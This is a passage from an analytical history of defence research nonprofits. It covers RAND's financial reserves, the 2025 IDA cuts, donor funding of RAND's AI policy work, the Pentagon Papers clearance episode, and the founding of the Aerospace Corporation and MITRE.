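### How long RAND could last

At the end of fiscal 2025, RAND had $376 million in financial assets it could draw on. Of this, $166.2 million was available for current use, and $209.8 million was in investments that its trustees had set aside but could release if necessary. RAND spent $544.4 million that year, or about $45 million a month.

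If the Defense Department stopped paying RAND and RAND cut no spending, it would fall short by about $15.4 million a month, and its full reserves would last about 24 months. If every federal agency stopped paying, the shortfall would be $26.8 million a month and the reserves would last 14 months. Without the trustees' investments, the reserves would last roughly 11 months in the first case and six in the second.

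These estimates are probably optimistic. They assume that RAND was breaking even, but its spending exceeded its unrestricted income by $13.3 million in fiscal 2025. RAND also owes about $85 million on bonds that paid for its headquarters, and the terms require it to keep either enough income to service the debt or a minimum level of cash. It has a $75 million line of credit with the same conditions, so the bank might refuse to lend when RAND most needed the money. Donors have restricted $260 million of its net assets, so RAND can't, for example, use a gift for its graduate school to pay its Air Force analysts.

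Even so, two years would give RAND a chance to find new work, shrink in an orderly way or wait for a new Secretary of Defense if it lost its largest sponsor. Few organizations that depend on government contracts would have that long.

But RAND's managers are unlikely to use up its reserves to protect every job. On October 21, 2025, three weeks after the fiscal year ended, RAND cut more than 11% of its global workforce, according to Briefly's *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce*. A spokesman gave no reason. Costs had risen by 17% in fiscal 2025 while contract and grant income stayed flat, so RAND may have hired too many people. It made the cuts even though its reserves could have paid for months of work. An analyst deciding how blunt to be will think about her own job as well as RAND's survival.

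RAND may also soon become more dependent on the Pentagon. Jamison reported that the large task order RAND won in July 2026 falls under a contract that could be worth $985.6 million. That is almost 1.8 times RAND's total revenue in fiscal 2025, although the work will presumably take several years.

### The cuts at the Institute for Defense Analyses

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), another nonprofit that runs federally funded centers, fared worse in 2025. For years it had supplied technical staff and analysis to the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created this office in 1983 because it suspected that neither lawmakers nor the Defense Department were getting honest reports of how weapons performed. By law, no weapon can go into full production without the office's approval.

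In late May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's civilian staff from 118 to 30 and ended all its contractor support. In his memo, he called much of the office's work "redundant" and "nonessential" and said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. IDA soon received a notice ending all its tasks for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

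IDA president Norton Schwartz, a retired Air Force general, told his staff that the loss affected the whole organization and that it could not keep its current number of employees. IDA had been uneasy for months but had considered this outcome unlikely. A spokesman told CBS News that IDA had decided to reduce its workforce but had not yet dismissed anyone.

IDA worked for many offices, but most of its defense clients reported to the same Secretary. Neither its long relationship with the testing office nor that office's legal duty to do the work prevented Hegseth from ending the contracts with a single memo. Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the cuts would amount to reversing a policy set by Congress, but IDA had already received notice.

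There is no evidence that an IDA finding provoked the decision, and an administration looking for savings might have targeted the office anyway. Still, weapons testers look for faults in programs that senior officials want to buy, so they are likely to have few defenders when budgets are cut. Hegseth's loss of support for IDA's client was enough to hurt IDA, even if IDA itself had done nothing to offend him.

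A similar order would hurt RAND less. Its work for the whole Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs brings in about 16% of its outside income, and its health research would continue. RAND's civilian and private funders protect it in a way that another Pentagon client would not.

### Donors and AI policy

Having many clients has reduced RAND's freedom to choose its questions. Unlike the open-ended contract of 1946, its contracts now generally state the work, the timetable and the date of the final report, according to the notes to its accounts. RAND tells prospective clients that its topics are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". Project AIR FORCE still starts some of its own studies, but much of RAND works more like a firm that does research to order.

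Gifts can restore some of that freedom. RAND says it uses philanthropy for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients. It also pays for some work from its endowment, but it drew only $15.3 million in fiscal 2025, less than 3% of its spending. Donors gave much more, though they placed restrictions on about three-quarters of the money. At the end of the year, a single donor, unnamed in the accounts, accounted for about 68% of the gifts promised but not yet paid.

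AI policy has been the most contentious use of this money. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long treated catastrophic risk from AI as a priority.

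Critics thought this gave one wealthy couple too much influence over federal policy. They argued that the funder's concerns distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and that rules designed around extreme risks could favor the largest AI companies. Moskovitz had also been an early investor in one of those companies, Anthropic.

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was himself a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors. He stepped down in December 2023, and Anthropic said this was to avoid possible conflicts with his work at RAND. RAND had left Douglas Aircraft to solve the same problem of independence from suppliers. Resigning was the right remedy, because an adviser on AI rules should not help oversee a company that has to follow them.

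The criticism of the grants is harder to settle. Matheny was worried about the dangers of advanced AI well before he came to RAND, so the funder may have made the grants because it already agreed with him. In that case the grants would not have changed his mind, but they would have paid for more people to work on the questions he and the funder considered important. The reporting did not show that a donor had altered a finding.

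RAND's standard answer to doubts about its funding, on AI or any other subject, is that its research is "guided solely by evidence and data", whoever pays. It also publishes a list of its funders. This is a reasonable answer to someone who suspects RAND of changing its conclusions to suit its funders, but it is less reassuring to someone who thinks donors chose the subject, since RAND itself says that grantmakers' requests largely determine what it studies.

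The concentration score for RAND as a whole would not show this problem. A $15 million grant is about 3% of RAND's outside income in fiscal 2025 and adds only 0.001 to the score. But if a research team gets 90% of its budget from one foundation, that team's own score is at least 0.81, and its members know their jobs depend on that foundation. RAND could survive losing the foundation, but the team might not, much as RAND outlived its institute in New York.

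## Security clearances and the Pentagon Papers

RAND's many sponsors give it some protection against budget cuts. But its military research depends on classified records, which the government can withhold without cutting RAND's budget. The government apparently came close to withholding them in 1971, after a former RAND analyst leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War.

### How a facility clearance works

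A facility clearance is the government's permission for an organization to hold classified material. Before an organization can get one, a government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must show that some piece of work requires sharing such material with the organization. The government then checks who owns and controls the organization and investigates its top managers, who need personal clearances. The organization agrees to follow the government's security rules, appoints a security officer and lets inspectors in.

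To read a war plan, an analyst needs a personal clearance at the right level and a "need to know", meaning that the analyst's work requires that document. Even then, the analyst can't keep the plan in an office that has lost its facility clearance. The government can therefore stop the classified work of a thousand people with one decision about their employer, without finding fault with any of them.

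Under current rules, officials can invalidate an organization's clearance, which stops the organization from receiving new classified material except what it needs to finish essential contracts. They can also revoke the clearance, and the organization then has to give up the classified material it holds. The courts are unlikely to be much help to an organization that loses its clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a laborer at a submarine base, the Supreme Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance.

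Without security clearances, RAND could still have studied housing or publicly available military budgets, but Wohlstetter's team could not have worked out how many bombers would survive a Soviet attack. American Heritage describes the security at RAND's building, which had a guard in the lobby, doors that opened only for people with a special pass, and a library with a top-secret section.

Most agencies rely on the Pentagon to oversee their contractors' security. Its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency now oversees facility clearances for the Defense Department and more than 30 other agencies. In 1971, the Defense Supply Agency's Office of Industrial Security was responsible for overseeing RAND, according to *Document of the Month* (Williams, 2019), an article by an official Pentagon historian.

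### The study in RAND's safe

In June 1967 McNamara, who had lost faith in the Vietnam War, ordered a history of how the United States had become involved in it. Morton Halperin, the Pentagon official who supervised the project, expected six or eight people to finish it in three or four months. The history took 36 analysts a year and a half and ran to 47 volumes and 7,000 pages (Correll, *The Pentagon Papers*, 2007). One of the analysts was Daniel Ellsberg, an economic theorist who had first joined RAND in 1958.

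The team hid the project even from the White House, because Halperin feared that President Johnson would cancel it. The team produced only 15 copies, two of which went to RAND, mainly for safekeeping rather than research. As Johnson's presidency ended, Halperin and two colleagues, Paul Warnke and Leslie Gelb, expected to leave the Defense Department and wanted somewhere secure to keep their papers. Halperin telephoned Rowen, RAND's president, who agreed to store them.

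Halperin described the terms in his 1973 testimony at Ellsberg's trial, excerpted in Famous Trials' *United States v Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo*. RAND would lock the study in a top-secret safe but leave it out of the system it used to track such documents. Anyone at RAND who wanted to read it would need approval from two of the three men.

Halperin said this would let the three see their papers without having to persuade a RAND security officer that they needed to, and would keep the study from circulating widely at RAND. It would also keep the study off RAND's inventories. Under RAND's clearance, officials from its sponsors, the Air Force and the Defense Department, could normally inspect those inventories to see which secrets its analysts held. Some of these officials were not supposed to know that the study existed.

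RAND's security officer testified that, to his knowledge, nobody had entered the study in the top-secret register, given it a control number or attached a cover sheet, all of which RAND's manual required. He knew of no Defense Department contract that it belonged to. As far as he knew, the only rule RAND had followed was to store the volumes properly.

Early in 1969 Rowen asked Halperin to let Ellsberg read the study for a Defense Department project on the lessons of Vietnam. Halperin consulted the other two and refused. When Rowen asked again, Halperin and Gelb agreed, partly because RAND was doing them a favor by keeping the papers. By then, Correll writes, Halperin was working for Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. On March 3 Ellsberg signed for five of the documents and certified that he would not reproduce them.

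Daniel Ellsberg began copying the Pentagon Papers on the night of October 1, 1969, after turning against the war. He carried the study out of RAND in batches in his briefcase, copied it at an advertising agency with Anthony Russo, a former RAND colleague, and returned each batch the next morning. He left RAND in 1970, according to its statement on his death (RAND, 2023). He offered the papers to Kissinger and to Senators William Fulbright and George McGovern, among others, but none would take them. In March 1971 he made them available to Neil Sheehan of *The New York Times*, which began publishing them on June 13.

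### The government's measures against RAND

The Office of Industrial Security sent military officers to Santa Monica and Washington to collect RAND's copies of the Pentagon Papers. The Defense Supply Agency then investigated, and its director, Lieutenant General Wallace Robinson, blamed Ellsberg and RAND. He found that RAND had moved the study to California without telling his agency and had never registered it. He also said that Ellsberg had used the study for 15 months with an old clearance and no need to know, and that RAND officials had probably known what Ellsberg was doing.

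Robinson was defending his own inspectors, which is a reason for some caution about his findings. RAND's security officer confirmed that the study was missing from the register. But Ellsberg was working on a Defense Department project about Vietnam, so he plausibly needed to read the department's history of Vietnam. Williams's summary of the findings also omits that Pentagon officials had asked RAND to keep the study out of its records.

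Defense Secretary Melvin Laird reportedly went further and had the Air Force take custody of RAND's other classified documents. RAND's analysts could presumably have kept working, but the service whose plans they criticized would have controlled their access to those documents.

According to UMass Amherst, Ellsberg had also leaked a list of questions about the war that he had helped draft for Kissinger at RAND in 1969. The list alarmed the White House more than the Pentagon Papers did, because it concerned Nixon's own policies and suggested that Ellsberg might have other recent secrets.

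On June 28, 1971, the day Ellsberg surrendered in Boston, Nixon and Kissinger talked about who should have access to classified material. The Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log* (2024) lists "The President's instructions" as a topic, along with RAND, the Brookings Institution and a reduction in the number of people with clearances. Another of the staff's logs shows that a White House conversation a few days later covered an investigation of RAND, security clearances and the need-to-know rule. The logs give only topics, so they show that Nixon was interested in RAND's access but not what he ordered.

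### Minow's visit to the Pentagon

Newton Minow, a lawyer who had led the Federal Communications Commission under President Kennedy, was the chairman of RAND's board. In *Newton Minow recalls what happened to Rand when the Pentagon Papers*, a short recollection from about four decades later, he says the Defense Department announced it was canceling RAND's clearance. He thought this could have shut RAND down, and he went to Washington to see the deputy secretary, David Packard.

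Packard had founded the electronics company Hewlett-Packard with Bill Hewlett, a RAND trustee. Minow brought greetings from Hewlett, and when Packard asked how he was, Minow said not so good, because the Defense Department had taken away RAND's clearance. He then said he would hold a news conference the next morning to explain that the department itself had sent Ellsberg to RAND with a top-secret clearance.

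Packard consulted his lawyer, then told Minow that the order had come directly from the president and asked for a few days to renew the clearance. Minow canceled the news conference, and by his account Packard kept his word.

Minow's account flatters him, which is a reason to check it, and some of its details are imprecise. He calls Ellsberg a RAND employee at the time of the leak, though Ellsberg had left the year before. Minow's threat also rested on a doubtful claim, since it was Rowen who brought Ellsberg back to RAND after his years in government. Minow could have embarrassed the administration more by revealing that Pentagon officials had kept the study out of RAND's records, and that one of them had approved Ellsberg's access while on Kissinger's staff.

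The fullest history of RAND's work on the war is *RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010) by Mai Elliott, who had interviewed prisoners and defectors for RAND in Vietnam. In *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia* (Martini, Brigham and colleagues, 2010), the historian Edwin Moise writes that the publicity seemed for a while to threaten RAND's existence, and another historian, Marilyn Young, calls the effect of the leak nearly devastating. Neither mentions Minow, Packard or a canceled clearance. Elliott lacked much of RAND's internal correspondence, which was lost in a clear-out of old files. Jardini's dissertation stops in 1968, before the leak.

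Williams doesn't mention a cancellation either, although he writes about the agency that oversaw RAND's security. His article is short, so this is weak evidence. A more serious problem is that Minow remembers a public announcement, which should have been major news during the fight over the Pentagon Papers. Newspapers apparently reported Laird's custody order instead, and Minow may have remembered that order, or a private threat, as a formal cancellation.

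The White House logs support Minow's most surprising claim, that the order came from Nixon. They are not completely independent evidence, because the Nixon tapes were already well known when Minow wrote. Still, most likely Nixon ordered some restriction on RAND's access and Packard eased it within days. It is less certain that RAND ever formally lost its clearance.

If Minow's account is even roughly right, RAND's rescue depended on luck. He had a trustee who was the deputy secretary's old business partner, and a story that the department did not want in the newspapers. He does not describe a hearing or an appeal.

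### Rowen's resignation and the changes at RAND

Rowen announced his resignation in November 1971. *Henry S. Rowen, 90, RAND Chief Who Quit in Pentagon Papers Case* (Grimes, 2015) reports that some of RAND's military clients and trustees already disliked his focus on social policy, and that the leak was the final straw.

The leak was probably a larger cause of Rowen's departure than RAND's move into social research. Rowen had been Ellsberg's friend and mentor, had agreed to the irregular storage, and had asked again when Halperin refused Ellsberg access. He would have found it hard to assure the Pentagon that RAND now took security seriously. Some trustees may have disliked how far or how fast he had taken social research, but the trustees had chosen it before they chose him, and RAND continued it after he left.

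RAND's defense funding also suffered, though the effect of the leak is harder to separate here from that of the war's end. *RAND in Southeast Asia*, a review of Elliott's book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, attributes the decline to both events and says they encouraged RAND to look for clients outside the Defense Department. It gives no figures for either effect. RAND had closed its main Saigon office in late 1968 and was working for New York City before the leak, so the leak can only have sped up a change that was already under way.

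The dispute over dissent had also started earlier. In October 1969, the month Ellsberg began copying the Pentagon Papers, he and five colleagues published a letter calling for the United States to leave Vietnam within a year. Four other RAND researchers published a reply. Moise notes that the six had done considerably more work on Vietnam than the four who replied.

Many of their colleagues were furious, arguing that RAND owed the government the discretion that a lawyer owes a client and that the six had put Air Force funding at risk. One of the six, Mel Gurtov, recalled that RAND had tolerated dissent as long as it stayed "within the boundaries of secrecy and privacy". RAND's staff were policing open dissent to protect the Air Force contract 20 months before the *Times* published the Pentagon Papers, though the leak must have made such dissent look more dangerous.

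RAND should have followed its own manual, but that might not have been enough, because a register of who has a document doesn't prevent that person from copying it. According to Famous Trials, the prosecutor told the jury that Ellsberg also borrowed General Earle Wheeler's secret report on the war, this time from RAND's top-secret control officer, and returned it two weeks later. The prosecution said that he and Russo had copied other classified documents besides the study, and part of Wheeler's report also appeared in the *Times*.

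This helps explain why Nixon and Kissinger discussed reducing the number of people with clearances. Reducing that number is a more reliable way to prevent leaks, but it also leaves fewer people able to check what the government says about its wars.

### Many clients, one clearance

The concentration score used earlier for RAND's income can show how much a clearance matters. Suppose a center has ten equal clients. Its score of 0.1 suggests that it is very well protected. But suppose that seven of the ten pay for classified work and the Pentagon controls the center's clearance. The Pentagon can stop all seven projects at once, so they should count as one client:

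H = 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52

That is equivalent to about 1.9 equal clients, so the center is slightly less protected against this threat than if it had two. RAND was worse off when Rowen took over in 1967. Grimes reports that the Defense Department, the Air Force and NASA then supplied more than 90% of its contracts. If all that work had required a clearance, the score would have been at least 0.81, equivalent to about 1.2 clients. Some of it was surely unclassified, so this is an upper estimate of the danger. Rowen's housing and police studies offered protection because RAND could continue them without the Pentagon's permission.

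A center with a willing client can still be kept from doing the work. In 1971 the American military command in Vietnam barred David Elliott, a RAND researcher and Mai Elliott's husband, from returning to conduct more interviews. The command let him in only after White House staff pressured it.

Savings protect a center less against losing its clearance than against a budget cut. A center with two years of reserves could keep paying its analysts, but it couldn't give them classified material. The best analysts might leave, since another cleared employer can often take over their personal clearances. When Collbohm threatened to close RAND in 1962, the Air Force had reason to fear that it would lose his staff for good. But if the government had withdrawn RAND's clearance in 1971, it could have hoped that many of the same people would move to a more obedient contractor.

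## Separating advice from hardware: the Aerospace Corporation and MITRE

While Collbohm kept RAND out of missile engineering, a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, built its business on it. RAND's analysts could only recommend weapons, but Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers decided how the parts of the Atlas missile should fit together and told the manufacturers what to change. The company also wanted to become a manufacturer itself. The Air Force first tried to manage this conflict of interest by banning the company from making missile hardware. The ban did not satisfy the company's rivals or Congress, so the Air Force sponsored a nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, to take over much of the advisory work.

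### How Ramo-Wooldridge came to direct the missile program

In September 1953, Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge left Hughes Aircraft, where they had led the work on guided missiles. Thompson Products, which made car and aircraft parts, financed their new firm. Thompson controlled 49% of the stock and the founders controlled 51%, according to *The Legacy of TRW and Space Park* (Hromas, 2008). They planned to sell semiconductors and computers. But Ramo recalled in *NASA Oral History* (1999) that the Air Force called them in during the firm's first week because it had learned that the Soviet Union was well along in developing an intercontinental missile.

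In February 1954 a committee of scientists led by the mathematician John von Neumann urged the Air Force to put its missile program under a single group of exceptional engineers. The aircraft maker Convair was already working on the Atlas missile, but the committee doubted that any aircraft company had the technical depth to run the program. The Air Force didn't have enough engineers to run it alone.

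According to a history in the U.S. Air Force's *Report of the Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee* (1960), Donald Quarles, a senior Pentagon official, wanted a clear choice between two roles for Ramo-Wooldridge. It could advise with a small staff while an aircraft company ran the project, or it could take charge of the engineering with as many people as it needed. The Air Force chose the second option in September 1954.

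This gave Ramo-Wooldridge power over other firms, because a change to one part of a missile usually affected the rest. For example, a missile with a more powerful warhead could miss its target by more and still destroy it, but the extra weight required bigger engines and a different structure. When Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers chose between such designs, they made one contractor's job easier and another's harder. They also helped the Air Force evaluate companies' bids, according to Gruntman's *TRW and The Aerospace Corporation* (2004).

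They also learned a lot about those companies, including things a competitor would have loved to know. Every Saturday Ramo and General Bernard Schriever, who ran the program, spent three hours going over charts of tests, schedules and technical problems. The charts showed how many engineers each major contractor had on its payroll. If the number suddenly rose, Ramo recalled, he and Schriever knew the company had just lost work elsewhere and moved its people over.

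### The ban on missile hardware

The Air Force anticipated part of the problem. When Schriever's office recommended Ramo-Wooldridge for the job in August 1954, it specified that the firm would remain ineligible to develop or produce the missile or any of its components. The office presented this as an advantage, since a company with no missile to sell could judge other companies' work objectively.

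The program had the Atlas and a shorter-range missile, the Thor, ready in record time, and even the House committee that later objected to the arrangement praised the engineers for it. Neither the Air Force's report nor the quoted findings of the House committee describe a case in which Ramo-Wooldridge skewed a technical decision to benefit itself or Thompson Products.

Still, the ban left a lot of room for suspicion. Thompson Products, the largest stockholder, made missile components, so Ramo-Wooldridge had an indirect stake in hardware from the beginning. Its other divisions worked on computers, communications and controls. The company was also free to build spacecraft, which would be launched on the same rockets. Ramo said that before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, his board had approved buying land and building a spacecraft plant. The company's first spacecraft, Pioneer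 1, flew a year after Sputnik.

The contractors also expected the ban to end. In *'Nonprofits'* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1961), the House committee describes them as looking ahead "apprehensively" to the day when Ramo-Wooldridge would compete with them. Suppose a guidance company showed Ramo-Wooldridge its test results and production problems in 1957 because it had to do so to stay in the program. If Ramo-Wooldridge began selling guidance equipment in 1962, after the ban ended, its engineers would still remember what they had seen.

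As with Project RAND at Douglas, rivals had reason to share as little as possible, and incomplete data would make the engineers' advice worse.

Ramo-Wooldridge wasn't happy with the ban either. The House committee thought the company's fees were ample, but noted that its executives knew they could make more money from production. Thompson Products had invested partly because it wanted to enter new fields of manufacturing.

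### The merger of 1958

After Sputnik, Ramo renamed the missile division Space Technology Laboratories (STL). On October 31, 1958, the rest of Ramo-Wooldridge merged with Thompson Products to form Thompson Ramo Wooldridge, later shortened to TRW. STL became a separate corporation with its own board, chaired by General Jimmy Doolittle, who had led the 1942 raid on Tokyo. In 1959 TRW moved its computer, communications and controls divisions to another site, partly to keep them apart from STL.

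But TRW, a manufacturer, owned all of STL and would collect the profits of the subsidiary that directed the missile program. Before the merger, a manufacturer had held slightly less than half of the company that did this work. Gruntman writes that critics still charged that TRW had an unfair advantage, despite the internal barriers between STL and its parent. The charge was understandable, because rivals had no way to check what STL engineers told TRW executives.

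Ramo defended the arrangement before the House committee in 1959. He argued that STL differed from an ordinary company because it did only systems engineering, technical direction and laboratory work, and had no factory. He also said that it had to earn a "reasonable return" for its owner. The lack of a factory was a weaker distinction than it sounds, because a company that builds spacecraft one at a time can do a lot of manufacturing in a laboratory. STL had built Pioneer 1, and a second spacecraft, Explorer VI, was launched that August.

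STL was also growing fast. According to Hromas, Ramo-Wooldridge had 170 people working on ballistic missiles in 1954 and 1,961 in 1957. By the spring of 1960, STL had 3,680 employees.

### House Report 1121 and the Millikan committee

In September 1959 the House Committee on Government Operations published its findings as House Report 1121. The committee accepted that STL was doing important work that the Air Force could not do for itself, but it was more worried about the incentives of STL's executives, who had an obvious interest in building up the company and openly wanted to expand. STL complained that its profits were low, and the committee agreed that the figures supported this. The low profits probably did little to reassure rivals, because they gave STL another reason to look for better-paid work.

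The committee concluded that STL "must be converted to a nonprofit institution" if it was to have a future with the Air Force. It hoped that without the drive for profit, STL's staff would come to work more like public servants.

The same month, the Air Force Secretary asked a panel led by Clark Millikan of the California Institute of Technology to review the missile and space programs. The members included executives from Bendix and from Hughes Aircraft, the firm Ramo and Wooldridge had left. Both companies stood to gain if STL lost its privileged position, although the panel also had academics with less at stake.

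Millikan's panel reported early in 1960 that the arrangement had worked extremely well but had outlived the emergency that justified it. STL had grown far beyond the original plan, partly because the Air Force kept giving it extra tasks. Since 1954, several companies had also become capable of managing a missile project themselves.

The panel proposed to divide STL's work. The Air Force would still need a civilian adviser to plan ahead, sketch the first design of a new system, evaluate companies' proposals and monitor their progress. This adviser could not compete with the companies. The panel counted work on experimental systems and new technical approaches as competition, along with production hardware, which would rule out an adviser that built its own spacecraft. Competing companies would eventually take over the detailed direction of particular projects. They could take over the Thor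 and Atlas soon, but the Titan and Minuteman missiles and the current satellites would have to wait.

In background notes that not every member endorsed, the panel warned that only the Air Force could limit a nonprofit's growth, by controlling how much work it assigned, whereas the fee negotiated with a profit-making company might limit that company's growth automatically. The panel was treating a nonprofit adviser's dependence on the Air Force as a way to keep it under control.

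### What moved to Aerospace and what stayed with TRW

The Aerospace Corporation began in June 1960 as a nonprofit with the physicist Ivan Getting as president. It bought STL's recently finished research center in El Segundo, near Los Angeles. Hromas says that 1,700 of STL's 3,680 employees transferred to it. Gruntman says Aerospace hired more than 1,700 people in total by the end of 1960, many of them from STL, so the number of transfers was probably somewhat lower. Either way, many engineers were soon advising the same customer from the same building, but for an employer with no shareholders.

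Aerospace took over advance planning and general engineering oversight of missile and space systems, while STL kept detailed work on the missiles already under way. Hromas's list of STL's projects includes new versions of the Titan and Minuteman that started after Aerospace opened, and Gruntman writes that the company was still helping to keep the nation's missiles ready more than 40 years later. So TRW kept doing engineering for the Air Force's missile program while it built spacecraft. The important change was that the Air Force now had another group of engineers, with nothing to sell, who could check TRW's work.

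The split left TRW free to compete. In 1960 it bought 110 acres in Redondo Beach for a complex called Space Park and started construction that December. STL bid on satellites and won. Its Vela satellites, first launched in 1963, monitored for nuclear explosions, and its later spacecraft included Pioneer 10, which flew past Jupiter. Hromas puts STL's employment at 5,440 at the start of 1962, well above its level before the split.

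### Ramo's account of the split

In *Aerospace Corp*, a 1985 Los Angeles Times profile of the company, Ramo said he had originally suggested creating Aerospace. He saw that his firm would have a conflict of interest if it kept advising the Air Force, and he wanted it to be free to make space hardware. He said the firm took "a financial beating of millions of dollars" in the process.

The Air Force's version is less flattering to Ramo. According to the second part of *'Nonprofits'* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1961), the service decided to sponsor a new company after it became clear that STL was determined to keep making a profit. The magazine was sympathetic to the Air Force and keen to defend Aerospace, but its account fits what Ramo told Congress in 1959, when he argued that STL could be objective and still make a profit.

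Both versions could be largely true. The House committee had wanted STL to become a nonprofit, and TRW would then have lost the whole subsidiary. Under the plan the Air Force adopted, TRW lost fewer than half of STL's people and kept much of the missile work. Ramo might well have proposed this once he realized Congress would not accept the old arrangement. He may also have lost millions at first, because he gave up engineers and the fees they earned. But he gave them up to enter a market his executives had long considered more profitable.

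### MITRE and air defense

The Air Force had already used a nonprofit to solve a similar problem in air defense. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had designed SAGE, a network of radars and computers that tracked aircraft and guided interceptors toward them. By the late 1950s the Air Force needed engineers to fit new radars, missiles and planes from many manufacturers into the network, and to keep doing so for years. MIT's leaders thought this work did not belong in a university. A manufacturer could have done it, but would have had to judge its competitors' equipment.

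The MITRE Corporation was incorporated in July 1958 as a separate nonprofit to do the job, and several hundred of Lincoln's engineers moved to it. MITRE could advise on concepts and on how systems fitted together, but it could not design or manufacture products. Its president, C. W. Halligan, conceded that a company in the industry might be objective, but said other companies would doubt an evaluation by a competitor.

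MITRE had an easier start than Aerospace because it came from a university that sold no radars, so nobody had to buy out a parent company or decide which contracts it could keep. Millikan's panel had MITRE as a recent example, and one panel member, General James McCormack of MIT, was an early MITRE trustee.

Nonprofit advisers can also solve different problems. Aerospace gave contractors an overseer that would not compete with them. RAND's departure from Douglas Aircraft had similarly separated the Air Force's analysts from a contractor. MITRE did the same as Aerospace, and it also relieved MIT of a growing engineering business that the university didn't want.

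### Independent of industry, dependent on the Air Force

Max Golden, who would negotiate with Collbohm the following year, was the Air Force's general counsel in 1961. By his account, the Air Force had first given technical management to a manufacturer, then separated it from hardware production, and finally from the profit motive. Each step made the adviser more independent of industry but not of the Air Force. Golden told critics that the service remained "firmly in the driver's seat".

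That September the Air Force explained what this meant in a policy for the nonprofits it sponsored, including Aerospace, MITRE and RAND. Some of its rules protected suppliers. For example, trustees had to disclose private interests that might conflict with their duties. Contracting officers also had to follow a rule on government ownership of inventions, so that a nonprofit could not profit from technical information it had seen in other companies' files.

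Other rules gave the Air Force more control. It wanted to examine the nonprofits' business affairs almost as if they were part of the service, and to be consulted before they took work from other agencies or companies. The policy said this was compatible with freedom of thought on technical matters. That may be true of a single engineering judgment, but an adviser that must consult its main client before taking other work will find it hard to become less dependent on that client.

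Some of the nonprofits thought the policy was too severe, and the Air Force never applied it uniformly. Aerospace in particular fought over money.

Congress could also threaten Aerospace's income. In 1961, when the company was barely a year old, the House Appropriations Committee recommended cutting its budget for the next fiscal year from $35.2 million to $30.2 million, about 14%. The committee complained that the government was using nonprofits to get around civil service pay limits. Aerospace's defenders replied, correctly, that it had to compete with private industry for engineers.

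### The 1965 inquiry into Aerospace

The government reimbursed Aerospace for the approved costs of its work and also paid it a fee. For nonprofits sponsored by the Defense Department, the fee was generally 4% to 6% of estimated costs. Aerospace could spend the fee, unlike the reimbursements, largely as it liked, so arguments about the fee were also about how much freedom the company should have.

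The Air Force wanted to base the fee on what Aerospace needed. Aerospace wanted a fee based on the value of its work, as a commercial firm would get, and refused to tell the Air Force what it needed. The Air Force therefore estimated the company's needs and paid accordingly.

A House Armed Services subcommittee held hearings on the Aerospace Corporation in May 1965 and published its conclusions that August in *Aerospace Corporation, study of fiscal and management policy and control*. GAO's *Need For Improved Guidelines In Contracting For Research With Government-Sponsored Nonprofit Contractors*, a review from a few years later, reports that the subcommittee found Aerospace had consistently refused to disclose how it spent its fees. As a result, Aerospace had not used some Air Force money for its intended purposes and had spent money on things the Air Force never intended.

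Independent research was the clearest example. The Air Force regarded it as a good reason to pay a fee, because engineers who can follow their own ideas are easier to recruit and keep. From fiscal 1961 through 1964, Aerospace spent only $82,548 of its fees on such research. In the seven years to June 1967, it received $21.7 million in fees and put about two-thirds of them toward land, buildings and other assets costing $19.6 million. It had also bought land at Cocoa Beach, Florida, and San Bernardino, California, for an expansion it no longer planned.

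The subcommittee recommended abolishing the fee and giving the government title to Aerospace's land and buildings. It said if the fee was kept, the company should at least have to account for it regularly and in detail. It also wanted the government to reconsider whether outside organizations should plan and manage military space programs.

According to GAO, Aerospace replied that it had started to disclose its fee spending, that it had needed the early fees for construction, and that it had spent more than $1.7 million on independent research in the three years from fiscal 1965. GAO also criticized Aerospace for using fees to pay some executives more than the Air Force would approve. Aerospace answered that the excess was less than a quarter of 1% of its payroll each year.

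These answers are reasonable about the amounts, since a new engineering company needs buildings and the excess salaries came to about $100,000 in the worst year. They are much less convincing about the secrecy. Aerospace had asked for public money partly to do research, used most of it for something else, and would not tell the agency that paid. It is hard to see why the independence that should protect an engineer who gives unwelcome advice about a rocket should also protect a building program from scrutiny.

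### The argument over reserves

The inquiry did raise a harder question, which was whether the Air Force should let its adviser save enough to survive without it. In March 1964 the Air Force Secretary had accepted Aerospace's goal of saving $12.5 million by fiscal 1969. Aerospace's costs were $75 million a year, so that sum would have covered two months without income. When GAO reviewed its accounts, Aerospace had retained a little over $2 million in working capital, enough for about ten days. Most of its wealth was in buildings, which would be hard to sell quickly to pay salaries.

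After the hearings, the Air Force asked an eight-member group from one of its advisory boards to examine Aerospace and MITRE. The group concluded in December 1965 that the Air Force still needed both, but it opposed letting them save enough to become financially independent. It thought they would serve their purpose better if they still depended on their sponsor. It said buildings and savings were "at best a facade" and that their real security came from the Air Force's appreciation of their work.

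A Defense Science Board task force disagreed. Its members reviewed six research centers and reported in 1966 that a management fee was the only proven way to give such centers a desirable measure of independence. They wanted trustees to have wide discretion over how to use the fee.

GAO agreed more with the Air Force's group. It favored allowing a small reserve for temporary cuts and delayed contracts, with the government providing the buildings and working capital. It pointed out that Lincoln Laboratory and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory did good work in government-owned facilities with little or no fee. But universities ran both laboratories. Aerospace would have little left besides its land if it lost the Air Force, while MIT could lose Lincoln Laboratory and still have students, an endowment and other research.

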